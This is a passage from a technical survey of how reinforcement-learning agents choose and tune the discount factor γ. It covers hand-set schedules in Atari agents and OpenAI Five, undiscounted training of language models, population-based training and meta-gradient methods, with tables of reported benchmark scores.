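The usual explanation for why a low γ hurts learning was that it leaves too small a difference in value between the best action and the next best. Van Seijen and colleagues tried multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes the differences 100 times larger, and adding 100 to all values, which makes them relatively smaller. Neither had a significant effect. The researchers proposed instead that the problem is how much the differences vary from state to state. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 point is worth 0.5 from one step away and less than 0.000000000000001 from fifty steps away. If a learner minimises its average error over both states, getting the distant one right barely reduces that error.

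They addressed this by having the agent learn the logarithms of values, which makes the differences much more even. The modified agent solved the chain at low discount factors too. They then applied the idea to DQN, a standard Atari agent that estimates action values with a neural network, and searched for the best γ between 0.84 and 0.99 on six games. The best γ was 0.99 for the original DQN and 0.96 for the logarithmic version, so the best effective horizon fell from 100 steps to 25 even though the games and the scoring were the same. Discount factors of 0.1 and 0.5 did not help, possibly because the agent's other settings no longer suited them.

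*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent that learns to adjust a genetic algorithm while it runs. Larger discount factors helped the agent plan over a long run but made its learning less stable. It learned most effectively with the default discount factor of 0.99 and an adjusted reward.

### Raising γ by hand

If the best horizon grows with experience, a schedule that lengthens it during training should beat a constant γ. Amit and colleagues credit Prokhorov and Wunsch's 1997 paper on adaptive critic designs with showing the benefit of increasing γ as learning progresses.

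François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to Atari. Part of their inspiration was the marshmallow experiment, in which children could have one small reward now or two if they waited, and older children managed the wait better. They trained DQN with its usual settings, except that after every 250,000 steps they changed γ by the rule

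γ_new = 1 − 0.98(1 − γ_old)

Each application shrinks the distance between γ and 1 by 2%, so the effective horizon grows by about 2%. γ reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, or 80 applications, which implies that it started at about 0.95. The horizon therefore grew from roughly 20 steps to 100. γ then stayed at 0.99, the value the comparison agents used throughout.

| Game | Constant γ, 20 million steps | Rising γ, 20 million steps | Constant γ, 50 million steps | Rising γ, 50 million steps | Rising γ and falling learning rate, 50 million steps |
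|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | 4,072 | 6,095 | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| *Q\*bert* | 7,960 | 13,031 | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| *Breakout* | 363 | 356 | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| *Enduro* | 846 | 996 | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| *Beam Rider* | 8,699 | 9,741 | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
| *Space Invaders* | – | – | 1,976 | 1,954 | 2,750 |

At 20 million steps, the schedule helped in four of five games, by 64% in *Q\*bert*. At 50 million steps, its advantage in *Q\*bert* had shrunk to 8% and constant γ was slightly ahead in three of six games, so the schedule mostly made learning faster. Adding a learning rate that starts high and then falls improved scores in every game, but François-Lavet and colleagues did not report results for that learning rate with a constant γ, so the table does not show how much of the improvement depends on the rising horizon.

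The *Seaquest* average also combines very different results. Two of the five runs with rising γ scored above 11,000, more than twice the best run at constant γ, while the other three scored about 2,580, below the worst constant-γ run. François-Lavet and colleagues observe that a low γ reduces exploration and can leave the agent stuck in a mediocre policy, and raising γ later did not get those three runs out of one. Starting with a short horizon is therefore risky in games where the agent has to discover something before it can improve.

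Letting γ keep rising past 0.99 severely lowered scores in *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert* and made the agent greatly overestimate its future rewards. This limit was specific to the algorithm of the time, and by 2018 Pohlen and colleagues were training with γ at 0.999.

OpenAI used a rising γ on a much larger scale to train OpenAI Five, a system that played *Dota 2*, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the system beat the world champions in April 2019. Amit and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 description of it as an example of the same kind of scheduling. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the system's discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. At 2.1 seconds for every 16 steps, a horizon of 6,300 steps is nearly 14 minutes, about a third of an average game. Training passed error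 signals back through only 16 steps at a time, so the system had to learn about more distant rewards through bootstrapping.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest test of a schedule in a more recent agent. Its agent, BBF, learns each Atari game from about two hours of play. BBF periodically resets part of its neural network to keep early experience from having too much influence. During the 10,000 updates after each reset, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which lengthens the horizon from 33 steps to 333, or from about 2 seconds of play to 22. γ then stays at 0.997 for 30,000 updates, until the next reset.

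Over the same 10,000 updates, BBF also reduces n, the number of real rewards it collects before bootstrapping, from 10 to 3. Together, the changes to γ and n raise the weight of the agent's own estimate in each return, γⁿ, from 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74 just after a reset to 0.997³ = 0.99 at the end of the schedule, so the agent relies less on its estimates while they are poor.

Schwarzer and colleagues removed one component of BBF at a time and retrained the agent 15 times on each of 26 games. The rising γ outperformed a fixed one, but Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks it seventh in importance among ten BBF components, behind the larger network, the resets and the shrinking number of real rewards.

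Scarce data, the reason Jiang and colleagues give for a short horizon, does not fully explain BBF's schedule. A reset damages the network but leaves the stored experience intact, so the agent has more data after each reset than it had before the previous one. If scarce data were the only reason for a short horizon, γ would not need to return to 0.97. The return makes sense if unreliable value estimates are a separate reason, but Schwarzer and colleagues do not report a version in which γ rises only once.

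All these schedules move in one direction, at a pace and to a final value that people chose in advance. François-Lavet and colleagues called for an automatic method to adapt the learning rate, exploration and γ during training. Agent57, by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, later used a bandit to move from low to high γ.

### No discount in most language-model training

Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, usually with a discount factor of 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning terms apply to language models. The state is the user's prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is one complete response. The reward usually arrives only at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one.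 *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses this setup, with γ = 1 and no reward before the response is complete.

A language model's response always ends, so the undiscounted return is finite. Discounting would also greatly shrink late rewards: at γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token response is multiplied by about 0.00004 at the first token. Some of the usual reasons for a short horizon are also weaker here. The agent has no transition probabilities to estimate, since the next state is the old text plus one token. Yang and colleagues find that most methods learn from the full return and seldom bootstrap, so there are few value estimates for a lower γ to damp. Even with γ = 1, the horizon ends with the response, and later events count only if the reward reflects them.

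*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) rejects starting γ below 1 and raising it during training as impractical for language models. It argues that discounting suppresses the end-of-response reward that training is supposed to increase, and that changing γ changes the scale of the reward. For a 1,000-token response, moving γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the weight of the final reward at the first token from 0.37 to 0.90, although the model's answers are no better. Both objections weaken as responses get shorter. Over 100 tokens, even γ = 0.999 leaves 90% of the reward.

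Some researchers discount to encourage shorter responses. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a model's reasoning as a problem with γ below 1. If each token is a step and γ = 0.9999, a correct answer is worth 0.82 after 2,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000, so training favors correct answers that use fewer tokens. Here γ is part of the objective, as it is for an agent that should reach a goal quickly. An outer loop that scored only accuracy would not reward brevity, so it might not preserve the discount.

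Yang and colleagues report that nearly all language-model training keeps γ at 1, that researchers rarely try other values, and that nobody has yet applied adaptive schedules systematically. Language models therefore provide little evidence so far about which discount factor an outer loop would select.

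## Population-based training, from 2017

Population-based training (PBT) changes an agent's settings while it learns, so it can produce a schedule without anyone deciding in advance how fast the settings should change. It works by selection, like a genetic algorithm, but the agents keep what they have learned from one round to the next. Most population studies have held γ fixed. In the fullest record of a population in which γ did change, Elfwing and colleagues found no common direction across games. γ rose clearly in two games and stayed close to its starting value in three.

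### The algorithm

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained between 10 and 80 agents at once, each with its own neural network and its own randomly drawn settings. For reinforcement learning, the procedure is:

1. Each agent learns in the ordinary way under its own settings.
2. The program scores each agent by its average reward over its last 10 episodes.
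3. Once an agent has trained for a set number of steps since its last check, between 1 million and 10 million, the program ranks it against the others. This amount of training is the selection interval.
4. An agent in the bottom 20% discards its network and settings and copies both from a random member of the top 20%.
5. The program alters the copied settings, either multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2 or redrawing some from the original range.
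6. The agent resumes training from the copied network.

In a population of 40, the worst eight agents copy from the best eight. A copied learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0008 or 0.0012, unless the program redraws it. In another version of step 4, an agent compares itself with one other agent chosen at random and copies it only if that agent is better according to a statistical test.

Copying the network takes much less computation than restarting every generation from scratch, because the whole search takes no longer than one training run. But it also makes the results harder to interpret, since an agent's high score may come from its current settings, from what its ancestors learned under other settings, or from a lucky discovery. Jaderberg and colleagues count the rapid spread of lucky discoveries as a strength of PBT, but it also means that a value of γ can spread just because a lucky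 agent had it. In the Atari population whose family tree they drew, every final agent descended from the same initial agent.

PBT beat random search, in which the same number of agents keep the settings they start with. It raised the average human-normalised score from 93% to 106% on DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D tasks, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on six small *StarCraft II* tasks. On DeepMind Lab, copying both the networks and the settings worked better than copying only one of them. Agents there also did better when PBT changed their settings during training than when they used its final settings from start to finish. The value PBT ends on is therefore not necessarily the best fixed value.

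None of these experiments tuned γ. On DeepMind Lab, PBT adjusted the learning rate, the entropy cost (which encourages the agent to vary its actions) and the unroll length. On Atari, it adjusted the learning rate, the entropy cost and the intrinsic reward cost (the weight of an extra reward that the agent generates for itself). On *StarCraft II*, it adjusted only the learning rate. The Atari agents had two parts with fixed discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99, which had worked well on the same games before.

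Multiplying by 0.8 or 1.2 works better on 1−γ than on γ. When γ is 0.99, multiplying 1−γ gives 0.008 or 0.012, which changes the horizon from 100 steps to 125 or 83. Multiplying γ gives either 0.792, a horizon of about five steps, or 1.188, at which later rewards count for more than earlier ones. However, an increase and a decrease together multiply a setting by 0.96, so a setting that has no effect on the score tends to shrink. If that setting were 1−γ, horizons would slowly lengthen even without selection for longer horizons. *IMPALA* (2018) removed this bias by multiplying by either 1.2 or 1/1.2, though it tuned the learning rate, the entropy cost and an optimiser setting, not γ.

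### Why a long unroll is not a long horizon

Of the settings that Jaderberg and colleagues tuned, the unroll length is the closest to γ. It is the number of steps an agent plays before each update, and it determines how many real rewards enter the return before the agent bootstraps. Their DeepMind Lab agents used a network with memory, so the unroll length also limits how far back through that memory an error signal can travel.

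The agents began with unroll lengths between 5 and 50 steps. In a maze where the agent must remember a goal's location, the population's unroll length gradually increased. PBT scored 149 there, compared with 114 for random search. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the improvement to better use of memory.

A longer unroll leaves the effective horizon unchanged. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has the same weight whether the agent unrolls for 5 steps or 50. The unroll length changes how much the agent relies on its own value estimate to learn about that reward. The estimate enters the return with a weight of 0.99⁵ = 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61 after 50. A longer unroll therefore makes the agent less dependent on its estimates, but it also makes the sum of rewards noisier. The two settings can move in opposite directions, as in the schedule of the Atari agent BBF, where γ rises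 while the number of real rewards in the return falls.

### The path of γ in Tetris and Atari

Elfwing and colleagues did tune γ, using OMPAC (Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition), a method that appeared earlier in 2017 and closely resembles PBT. Twelve agents play 100 games each, and the program totals each agent's points. The best agent continues unchanged. The program fills the other 11 places by drawing agents at random, with probability proportional to their scores. The drawn agents keep their networks, but each of their settings has a 10% chance of a small random change. The settings are the learning rate, γ, λ (which controls how far back credit for a reward reaches) and two that control the temperature.

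When γ is above 0.5, the typical change is 5% of the distance between γ and 1. This changes the horizon by about 5 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 50 steps at γ = 0.999, so the search adjusts short and long horizons by about the same percentage.

Elfwing and colleagues tested the method on two small versions of Tetris and on three Atari games in which other agents had outscored their earlier agent. SZ-Tetris uses only the S-shaped and Z-shaped pieces, and the other version uses all the pieces on a 10×10 board. Every population started near γ = 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps.

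| Game | Path of γ | Final γ | Final effective horizon (steps) | Average final score, fixed settings | Average final score, OMPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZ-Tetris | Roughly stable | 0.9908 | 109 | 263 | 345 |
| 10×10 Tetris | Fell to about 0.98, then rose | 0.9886 | 88 | 4,900 | 9,000 |
| *Alien* | Fell for about 50,000 games, then rose | 0.9953 | 213 | 1,370 | 3,798 |
| *Amidar* | Roughly stable | 0.9880 | 83 | 762 | 1,395 |
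| *Assault* | Rose throughout | 0.9973 | 370 | 2,415 | 4,529 |

The Atari agents chose 15 actions a second, so their final horizons ranged from about 6 seconds in *Amidar* to 25 seconds in *Assault*. Games could last up to five minutes, which means even the 25-second horizon covered only 8% of a full-length game, although the program selected agents by their total score.

Scores rose by 31% to 177%, but these gains do not isolate the effect of γ because the other settings changed too. The learning rate fell about tenfold or more in every game. A population of 12 also gathers 12 times as much experience as a single agent.

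Chance could account for much of the movement in γ. Over 2,000 rounds of selection, a line of descent would undergo up to about 200 changes to γ. Even if γ had no effect on the score, random changes of 5% would typically change the horizon by a factor of two in either direction, giving a range of about 50 to 200 steps. Four of the five final horizons lie within that range or just outside it. *Assault* lies well outside, at 370 steps, and its γ rose throughout training. It provides the best evidence in this set that selection lengthened a horizon, but a single population could still have moved that far from 100 steps by chance. The early dips in *Alien* and 10×10 Tetris fit the theory that short horizons help while an agent knows little, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

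Elfwing and colleagues also started OMPAC populations from poor settings in SZ-Tetris. With γ fixed at 0.8 and a temperature that fell very slowly, agents scored 3 points on average, while a population that started from those settings ended at about 270. With an initial γ of 0.9 and the same slow cooling, the score was 84 with fixed settings and about 267 with OMPAC. Selection can recover from a bad start, but it may not have done so by raising γ, because faster cooling would also have offset the extra randomness that a low γ brings.

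### Other population searches that included γ

Later studies searched for γ alongside many other settings, and their results show little about which values won. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2022) replaced PBT's random changes with a statistical model that predicts which settings will work next. The method adjusted nine training settings, including γ, and six features of the networks. On Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, it scored 10,349, compared with 8,955 for ordinary PBT, which adjusted the same nine training settings. The paper describes schedules with falling learning rates, growing batches of data and, on Ant, wider networks, but it reports no trend in γ.

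The range for γ ran from 0.9 to 0.9999, which corresponds to horizons of 10 to 10,000 steps, but the program sampled γ evenly, so half of all draws gave a horizon of less than 20 steps and only a tenth gave one of more than 100. Each population started with 24 agents, of which two or three would have had a horizon above 100 steps. On most tasks, the program then kept the best eight after only 1 million steps, so the few agents with long horizons had to perform well early to be kept.

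Sampling γ from a short list of values can make long horizons more likely. *SINDy-RL* (2024) used PBT on a simulated swimmer with γ restricted to 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and 1. Half of these values give a horizon of more than 100 steps. The population had 20 agents, and selection took place after every 50 policy updates.

Bai and Cheng (2024), in *Generalized Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization in Reinforcement Learning*, fixed γ at 0.99 in their main experiments and tuned four other settings. In a further test on two simulated robots, they tuned seven settings, including γ between 0.95 and 1, but did not report the selected values. Both their method and ordinary PBT did worse with seven settings than with four. The drop may have nothing to do with γ, because the test also added two settings unrelated to it and a larger search is harder for a small population.

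Shahid, Narang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Population-Based Reinforcement Learning with GPU Accelerated Simulation*, likewise kept γ at 0.99 for agents trained with PPO. They tuned the entropy cost, the randomness of the agent's actions and a limit on how quickly the policy may change. Populations beat single agents with fixed settings on three of four robot tasks. Because γ was fixed for the PPO agents, their results don't show which value selection would favour.

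### How early selection removes far-sighted agents

PBT selects agents by their current performance, so it can eliminate those that learn slowly but end up better. Suppose an agent with a high γ would score 60 after 10 million steps and 200 after 50 million, while an agent with a low γ scores 100 throughout. Selection at 10 million steps replaces the high-γ agent with a copy of the low-γ agent whose γ is slightly altered, so the population loses both the high γ and everything the agent had learned under it. Selection at 50 million steps would have kept the high-γ agent. If its score rises steadily, it catches up at about 21 million steps, and selection before then favours the agent that ends up worse.

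This is called greedy selection, and an undiscounted outer criterion does not prevent it. A whole-game score gives full weight to points that arrive late in a game, and experiments in 2020 showed that selection on long-run scores can even produce far-sighted behaviour in agents with γ = 0. But the score at 10 million steps does not measure how well the agent will play at 50 million. The problem is worse for meta-gradients, which usually account for the effects of only one or a few updates.

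Changes to γ are especially likely to be evaluated too early because agents inherit their networks. If a copy's γ changes from 0.99 to 0.995 in a task with steady rewards, its inherited value estimates are half the right size, and the copy has to correct them before it can benefit from the longer horizon. The selection interval may be too short for this.

A longer interval also has drawbacks. It allows fewer rounds of selection. A run of 1 billion steps has 1,000 rounds if selection happens every 1 million steps, but only 20 if it happens every 50 million. Poor agents also run for longer before they are replaced, using computation that could have gone to better ones. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found that the best interval differed between tasks. Of the four intervals tested, 50 million steps worked best for Humanoid, a simulated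 two-legged robot, and 25 million for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

### Protecting agents that improve late

The simplest remedy is to delay selection. *IMPALA* allowed no selection during the first 20 million frames, so that quick early learners would not take over the population. Wan and colleagues used longer intervals between selections early in training for two difficult tasks, Humanoid and Hopper. On Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, agents often got stuck standing still to collect the reward for staying upright. Starting with an interval of 5 million steps and gradually shortening it to 1 million raised their method's score by 14% on Hopper and 15% on Humanoid, compared with a constant interval of 1 million.

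Shorter intervals do not always lower scores. When Bai and Cheng cut the interval from 50,000 steps to 10,000, the score of ordinary PBT with four agents fell from 5,347 to 4,051 on Ant but rose from 4,911 to 5,161 on HalfCheetah. Their method pairs agents at random, and the loser copies the winner's network and moves its settings towards the winner's. Since an agent has to beat only its partner, one that improves late is more likely to survive. With four agents and the longer interval, the method beat PBT by up to 32% on five of six robot tasks and roughly matched it on the sixth.

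In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) introduce FIRE PBT, which selects some agents by how fast they can improve. They developed it mainly for tuning the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate usually improves performance at once, so ordinary PBT lowers it too soon and misses larger gains later. FIRE PBT divides the population into groups, one of which selects on current performance, as in ordinary PBT. To judge an agent in another group, a separate worker copies its network and trains the copy under the settings of the best agent in the next, greedier group. FIRE PBT then compares how quickly these copies improve from similar levels of performance.

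On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, networks trained with PBT's learning-rate schedules reached 71.7% accuracy. Those trained with FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5%, close to the 76.6% from a hand-tuned schedule. On Ant and Humanoid, where the researchers tuned the learning rate and a limit on policy changes, FIRE PBT learned faster than PBT and random search and finished with higher scores.

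Dalibard and Jaderberg did not tune γ, and their test might not suit it. A network trained under a high γ would be tested under the greedier group's γ, which is likely to be lower if short horizons produce gains sooner. If a high γ helps only while the agent keeps using it, the test would not detect the benefit.

Doulazmi and colleagues instead let some agents train for longer before judging them. Their method, MF-PBT, divides 32 agents into four groups with selection intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. When an agent from a slower group beats a weak one in a faster group, the weak agent copies its network and settings. When an agent from a faster group beats a weak one in a slower group, the weak agent copies only the network, which prevents settings that produce quick gains from spreading to the slower groups. A version that copied settings in both directions did worse.

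They tuned the learning rate and entropy cost on five simulated robots and compared the best agent from each population. Ordinary PBT performed selection every 1 million steps.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
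| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

The effect of greedy selection is clearest on Walker2D, another two-legged robot. PBT was ahead of random search at 50 million steps, but gained only 48 points in the next 950 million, while random search more than doubled its score. By 1 billion steps, PBT was behind random search on four of the five tasks. MF-PBT finished ahead of PBT on all five, by 12% to 147%. The comparison does not include FIRE PBT, which has no public implementation.

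Apart from any badly chosen settings, repeated copying could also hurt PBT by making the population too uniform. When Doulazmi and colleagues fixed all the settings and let selection copy only networks, PBT could still fall behind agents that trained independently for this reason. Increasing the population from 32 agents to 80 greatly improved PBT's results on Hopper but was not enough on Walker2D.

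Doulazmi and colleagues did not tune γ either, but their method would work in the invented example above. The far-sighted agent would lose its place in a group with an interval of 1 million or 10 million steps. In a group with an interval of 25 million, it would score about 112 against 100 at the first selection and survive. Agents in the groups with shorter intervals could then copy its γ along with its network.

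## Meta-gradients that tune the discount factor, from 2018

Population-based training evaluates a discount factor by training agents under it for millions of steps. A meta-gradient method needs only one agent and one update to compute a gradient for adjusting the discount factor. Xu and colleagues tuned γ this way on 57 Atari games and outperformed every fixed value they tried. However, the direction γ moves depends heavily on a second discount factor, the reference γ′ that researchers set in the outer criterion. In *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020) report that their agent's main γ converged to that reference.

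### From one update to a new γ

The agent is a neural network whose weights, θ (theta), determine both its policy and its value estimates. The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays a short stretch of the game, τ, and updates its weights under the current γ. The new weights are θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, γ), where f is the ordinary learning rule.
2. The program tests the new weights on a fresh stretch, τ′. The outer criterion J′ estimates how good the new policy is there, with later rewards discounted by the fixed γ′.
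3. The program calculates how J′ would have changed if γ had been slightly different during the update. By the chain rule, dJ′/dγ = ∂J′/∂θ′ × dθ′/dγ.
4. The program moves γ a small distance in the direction that raises J′, and the agent continues from its new weights.

In step 3, ∂J′/∂θ′ measures how a small change in the weights affects the test result, and dθ′/dγ measures how a small change in γ affects the weights. Their product is the meta-gradient.

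Suppose an agent with γ = 0.98 can have 1 point now or 3 points after 100 steps, and has just chosen to wait. Leaving bootstrapping aside, it discounts the 3 points to 0.40. With γ = 0.981 it would have discounted them to 0.44, and the update would have left it slightly more inclined to wait. The test then uses a reference discount factor, γ′, to determine whether more waiting is an improvement. For the same agent and experience, the program raises γ if γ′ = 0.99, because the 3 points then count as 1.10, which is better than 1. It lowers γ if γ′ = 0.98, because they then count as only 0.40.

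The fresh stretch in step 2 guards against choosing a γ that only fits chance events in the first one. Xu and colleagues took this idea from Richard Sutton's 1992 work on tuning learning rates. Using a fresh stretch requires no extra experience, because each stretch can be training data for one update and test data for another.

The exact value of dθ′/dγ is hard to compute. The old weights θ also depend on earlier values of γ, so the full formula is

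dθ′/dγ = (I + ∂f/∂θ) × dθ/dγ + ∂f/∂γ

where I is the identity matrix and ∂f/∂θ is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network. Xu and colleagues replace it with a running total, z′ = μz + ∂f/∂γ, in which μ sets how quickly the influence of earlier updates fades. On Atari they set μ to 0. The program then considers only what γ did to the latest update and ignores everything it did before.

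To keep γ between 0 and 1, the program adjusts a number x and computes γ = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The effective horizon is then 1 + eˣ, so adding 0.7 to x roughly doubles it, for example from 100 steps to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The program therefore searches long horizons as finely as short ones, in percentage terms, unlike a program that mutates γ directly.

### Telling the network which γ applies

When γ changes, the agent's value estimates still reflect the old γ, as they do in population-based training. Xu and colleagues therefore give the network γ as an extra input, encoded as 16 numbers through a mapping that the network learns. The network can then learn the value of a state under several discount factors and adjust its estimates as soon as γ changes.

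When the network did not receive γ as an input, tuning γ gave a lower median score than keeping it fixed. With γ′ = 0.995, leaving out this input lowered the median score from 267.9% to 183%, while an agent with γ fixed at 0.995 scored 211.9%.

Zahavy and colleagues found a much smaller drop in score when they rebuilt the agent in different software. Their version scored 243% with a fixed γ of 0.995 and 240% with a tuned γ and no extra input. It reached 280.6% with the input and with λ, which controls how far back credit is passed, tuned as well.

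In both versions, tuning γ improved the score only when the network also received γ as an input. One explanation is that the input keeps the value estimates up to date as γ changes. Another is that learning values under several discount factors helps train the network, whichever γ the outer loop selects. Testing an agent that received γ as an input while γ drifted randomly would help to distinguish these explanations.

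### A chain of signal and noise

Before turning to Atari, Xu and colleagues tested the method on a ten-step chain in which the agent predicts returns but doesn't choose actions. Leaving an odd-numbered state always gives a reward of 0.1, while leaving an even-numbered state gives a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each state has its own γ, which multiplies all rewards received after the agent arrives there. The outer criterion was the squared error of the predictions against the undiscounted return, so γ′ was 1.

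From the first state, the expected total reward is 0.5, which comes from five rewards of 0.1. A single undiscounted return also contains five random rewards, which give it an average squared error of 5. If γ is 0 in the even-numbered states, the return stops before the first random reward and is always 0.1. This is 0.4 too low, but the squared error is only 0.16.

The learned discount factors followed this pattern, high in the odd-numbered states and low in the even-numbered ones. So although the criterion had no discount, the method shortened the horizon wherever the next reward was mostly noise. With enough experience, the random rewards would average out and the constant error of 0.4 would matter more. Jiang and colleagues analysed this trade-off.

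Separate discount factors for each state brought no significant benefit in preliminary Atari tests, so the main experiments tuned a single γ in each game.

### Results on 57 Atari games

Xu and colleagues trained IMPALA agents for 200 million frames per game. They scored each agent both from points sampled from human play and from the normal start followed by a random number of idle moves. The table gives the median human-normalised score.

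| Agent | γ (fixed) or γ′ (tuned) | Starts from human play | Starts after idle moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ | 0.99 | 144.4% | 191.8% |
| Fixed γ | 0.995 | 211.9% | 257.1% |
| Fixed γ | 0.998 | 208.5% | 210.7% |
| Fixed γ | 0.999 | 114.9% | 153.0% |
| Tuned γ | 0.99 | 233.2% | 280.9% |
| Tuned γ | 0.995 | 267.9% | 275.5% |
| Tuned γ and λ | 0.99 | 221.6% | 242.6% |
| Tuned γ and λ | 0.995 | 292.9% | 287.6% |

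Among the fixed discount factors, 0.995, a horizon of 200 steps, gives the highest score. The agent does worse at 0.999 than at 0.99. This pattern is consistent with a longer horizon capturing more rewards but making them harder to estimate.

From human starts, tuning γ raised the median score by 61% over a fixed γ of 0.99 and by 26% over a fixed γ of 0.995, with γ′ matching the fixed γ in each comparison. From idle starts, the gains were 46% and 7%. The method therefore helped less where researchers had already found a good γ by hand. Tuning λ as well raised the score when γ′ was 0.995 and lowered it when γ′ was 0.99.

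The agent with a tuned γ outscored the best fixed agent from both kinds of start, even though the criterion used γ′ = 0.99, which gave it an effective horizon of only 100 steps. Finding 0.995 automatically would not have produced this result. Unlike the fixed agents, the tuned agent could use a different γ in each game and change it during training, and its network received γ as an input. The medians do not show which of these differences mattered.

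A stricter comparison would have used the best fixed γ for each game. Elfwing and colleagues' populations ended with very different horizons in different games, which suggests that a single value for all 57 games is a weak baseline.

The extra calculation slowed training from about 20,000 steps a second to 13,000, and a full run on one game took about four hours. Xu and colleagues point out that population-based training with 24 agents, the number IMPALA's developers had used, would multiply the computation by 24. The meta-gradient method still needed some manual work. The researchers tried the four fixed values partly to find a good γ′, and they chose the method's other settings by its performance on six games.

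### Where γ went

Xu and colleagues plot γ during training for each game in two of these settings: γ alone with γ′ = 0.99, and γ and λ together with γ′ = 0.995. They don't tabulate the final values or describe a common direction across games. The curves can show whether γ rose or fell in a game and whether it settled, but not whether its movement raised the score, since the weights, the policy and γ all changed together. A direct test would replay the recorded path of γ in a new agent, or hold γ at its final value from the start, as Jaderberg and colleagues did with the hyperparameters chosen by population-based training.

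A training run was long enough for the optimiser to move γ almost anywhere in its range. The optimiser changes x by roughly 0.001 per update at most, so it can double the horizon in about 700 updates. If each step lasts four frames, a run of 200 million frames contains about 78,000 updates. If γ stayed near its starting value, the cause would therefore be a weak or inconsistent meta-gradient rather than too few updates.

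Zahavy and colleagues report more about the values γ reached. Their agent STAC (Self-Tuning Actor-Critic) tunes γ, λ, the weights of three parts of the learning rule, and a correction for experience that an older version of the policy collected. STACX adds two auxiliary tasks. Its network has a shared body and three heads, each with its own policy, value estimates and γ. Only the main head chooses actions. The other two learn from the same experience with their own settings, to improve the shared body.

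All three discount factors started at 0.99, and γ′ was 0.995. The main head's γ converged to 0.995, while the auxiliary discount factors often changed during training and went lower. Zahavy and colleagues illustrate these trends with one run of *James Bond* and report similar trends across games. STACX raised the median score over 57 games from 243% to 364%, and the score tended to rise as the agent tuned more settings.

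They caution that these paths prove that the settings adapt but not that adapting improves performance. Agents that tune their own settings score higher, and those settings change during training, but this is only indirect evidence that the changes raise the score. The evidence is especially weak for γ, because tuning γ alone, without giving it to the network as an input, left their agent's score almost unchanged.

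### The pull of the reference discount

STACX lengthened its horizon from 100 steps to 200, which was also the horizon of the outer criterion. Zahavy and colleagues had chosen that value because it did best in the manual search of 2018. With a γ′ of 0.98, a horizon of 50 steps, the same method would probably have shortened its horizon instead.

If the agent has unlimited experience and exact value estimates, and every update has the same small size, the update that raises J′ fastest follows the slope of J′. The agent computes exactly that slope when γ equals γ′. With any other γ, the update points in a different direction and raises J′ less.

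None of the three assumptions holds for real agents, so γ tends to move towards the reference value γ′ but can settle elsewhere. Noise may make a lower value better, as it did in the chain of ten steps. The size of the updates also changes with γ. In the choice between 1 point now and 3 points later, the meta-gradient would still raise γ even when γ = γ′ = 0.99, because a higher γ gives the 3 points more weight and so strengthens an update in the right direction.

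The auxiliary heads of STACX fit this account. The outer criterion is computed only on the main head, so an auxiliary γ affects the criterion only through the shared body of the network. The reference therefore constrains the auxiliary discount factors less, and they moved away from it.

The choice of reference value γ′ also still mattered with tuning. Zahavy and colleagues tried five values of γ′ in each of five games and compared STACX with ordinary IMPALA agents whose γ took the same values. STACX did better in 72% of these comparisons. Lower values hurt both agents in *James Bond* and *Chopper Command*, though they hurt STACX less. Changing the starting value of γ between 0.99 and 0.999 made little difference.

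### Value estimates that belong to the wrong γ

Meta-gradients can fail to move γ towards γ′ if the criterion bootstraps. The criterion should then use value estimates computed under γ′, but the agent has trained its estimates under γ. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022) show in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* that this mismatch can lower γ when it should rise.

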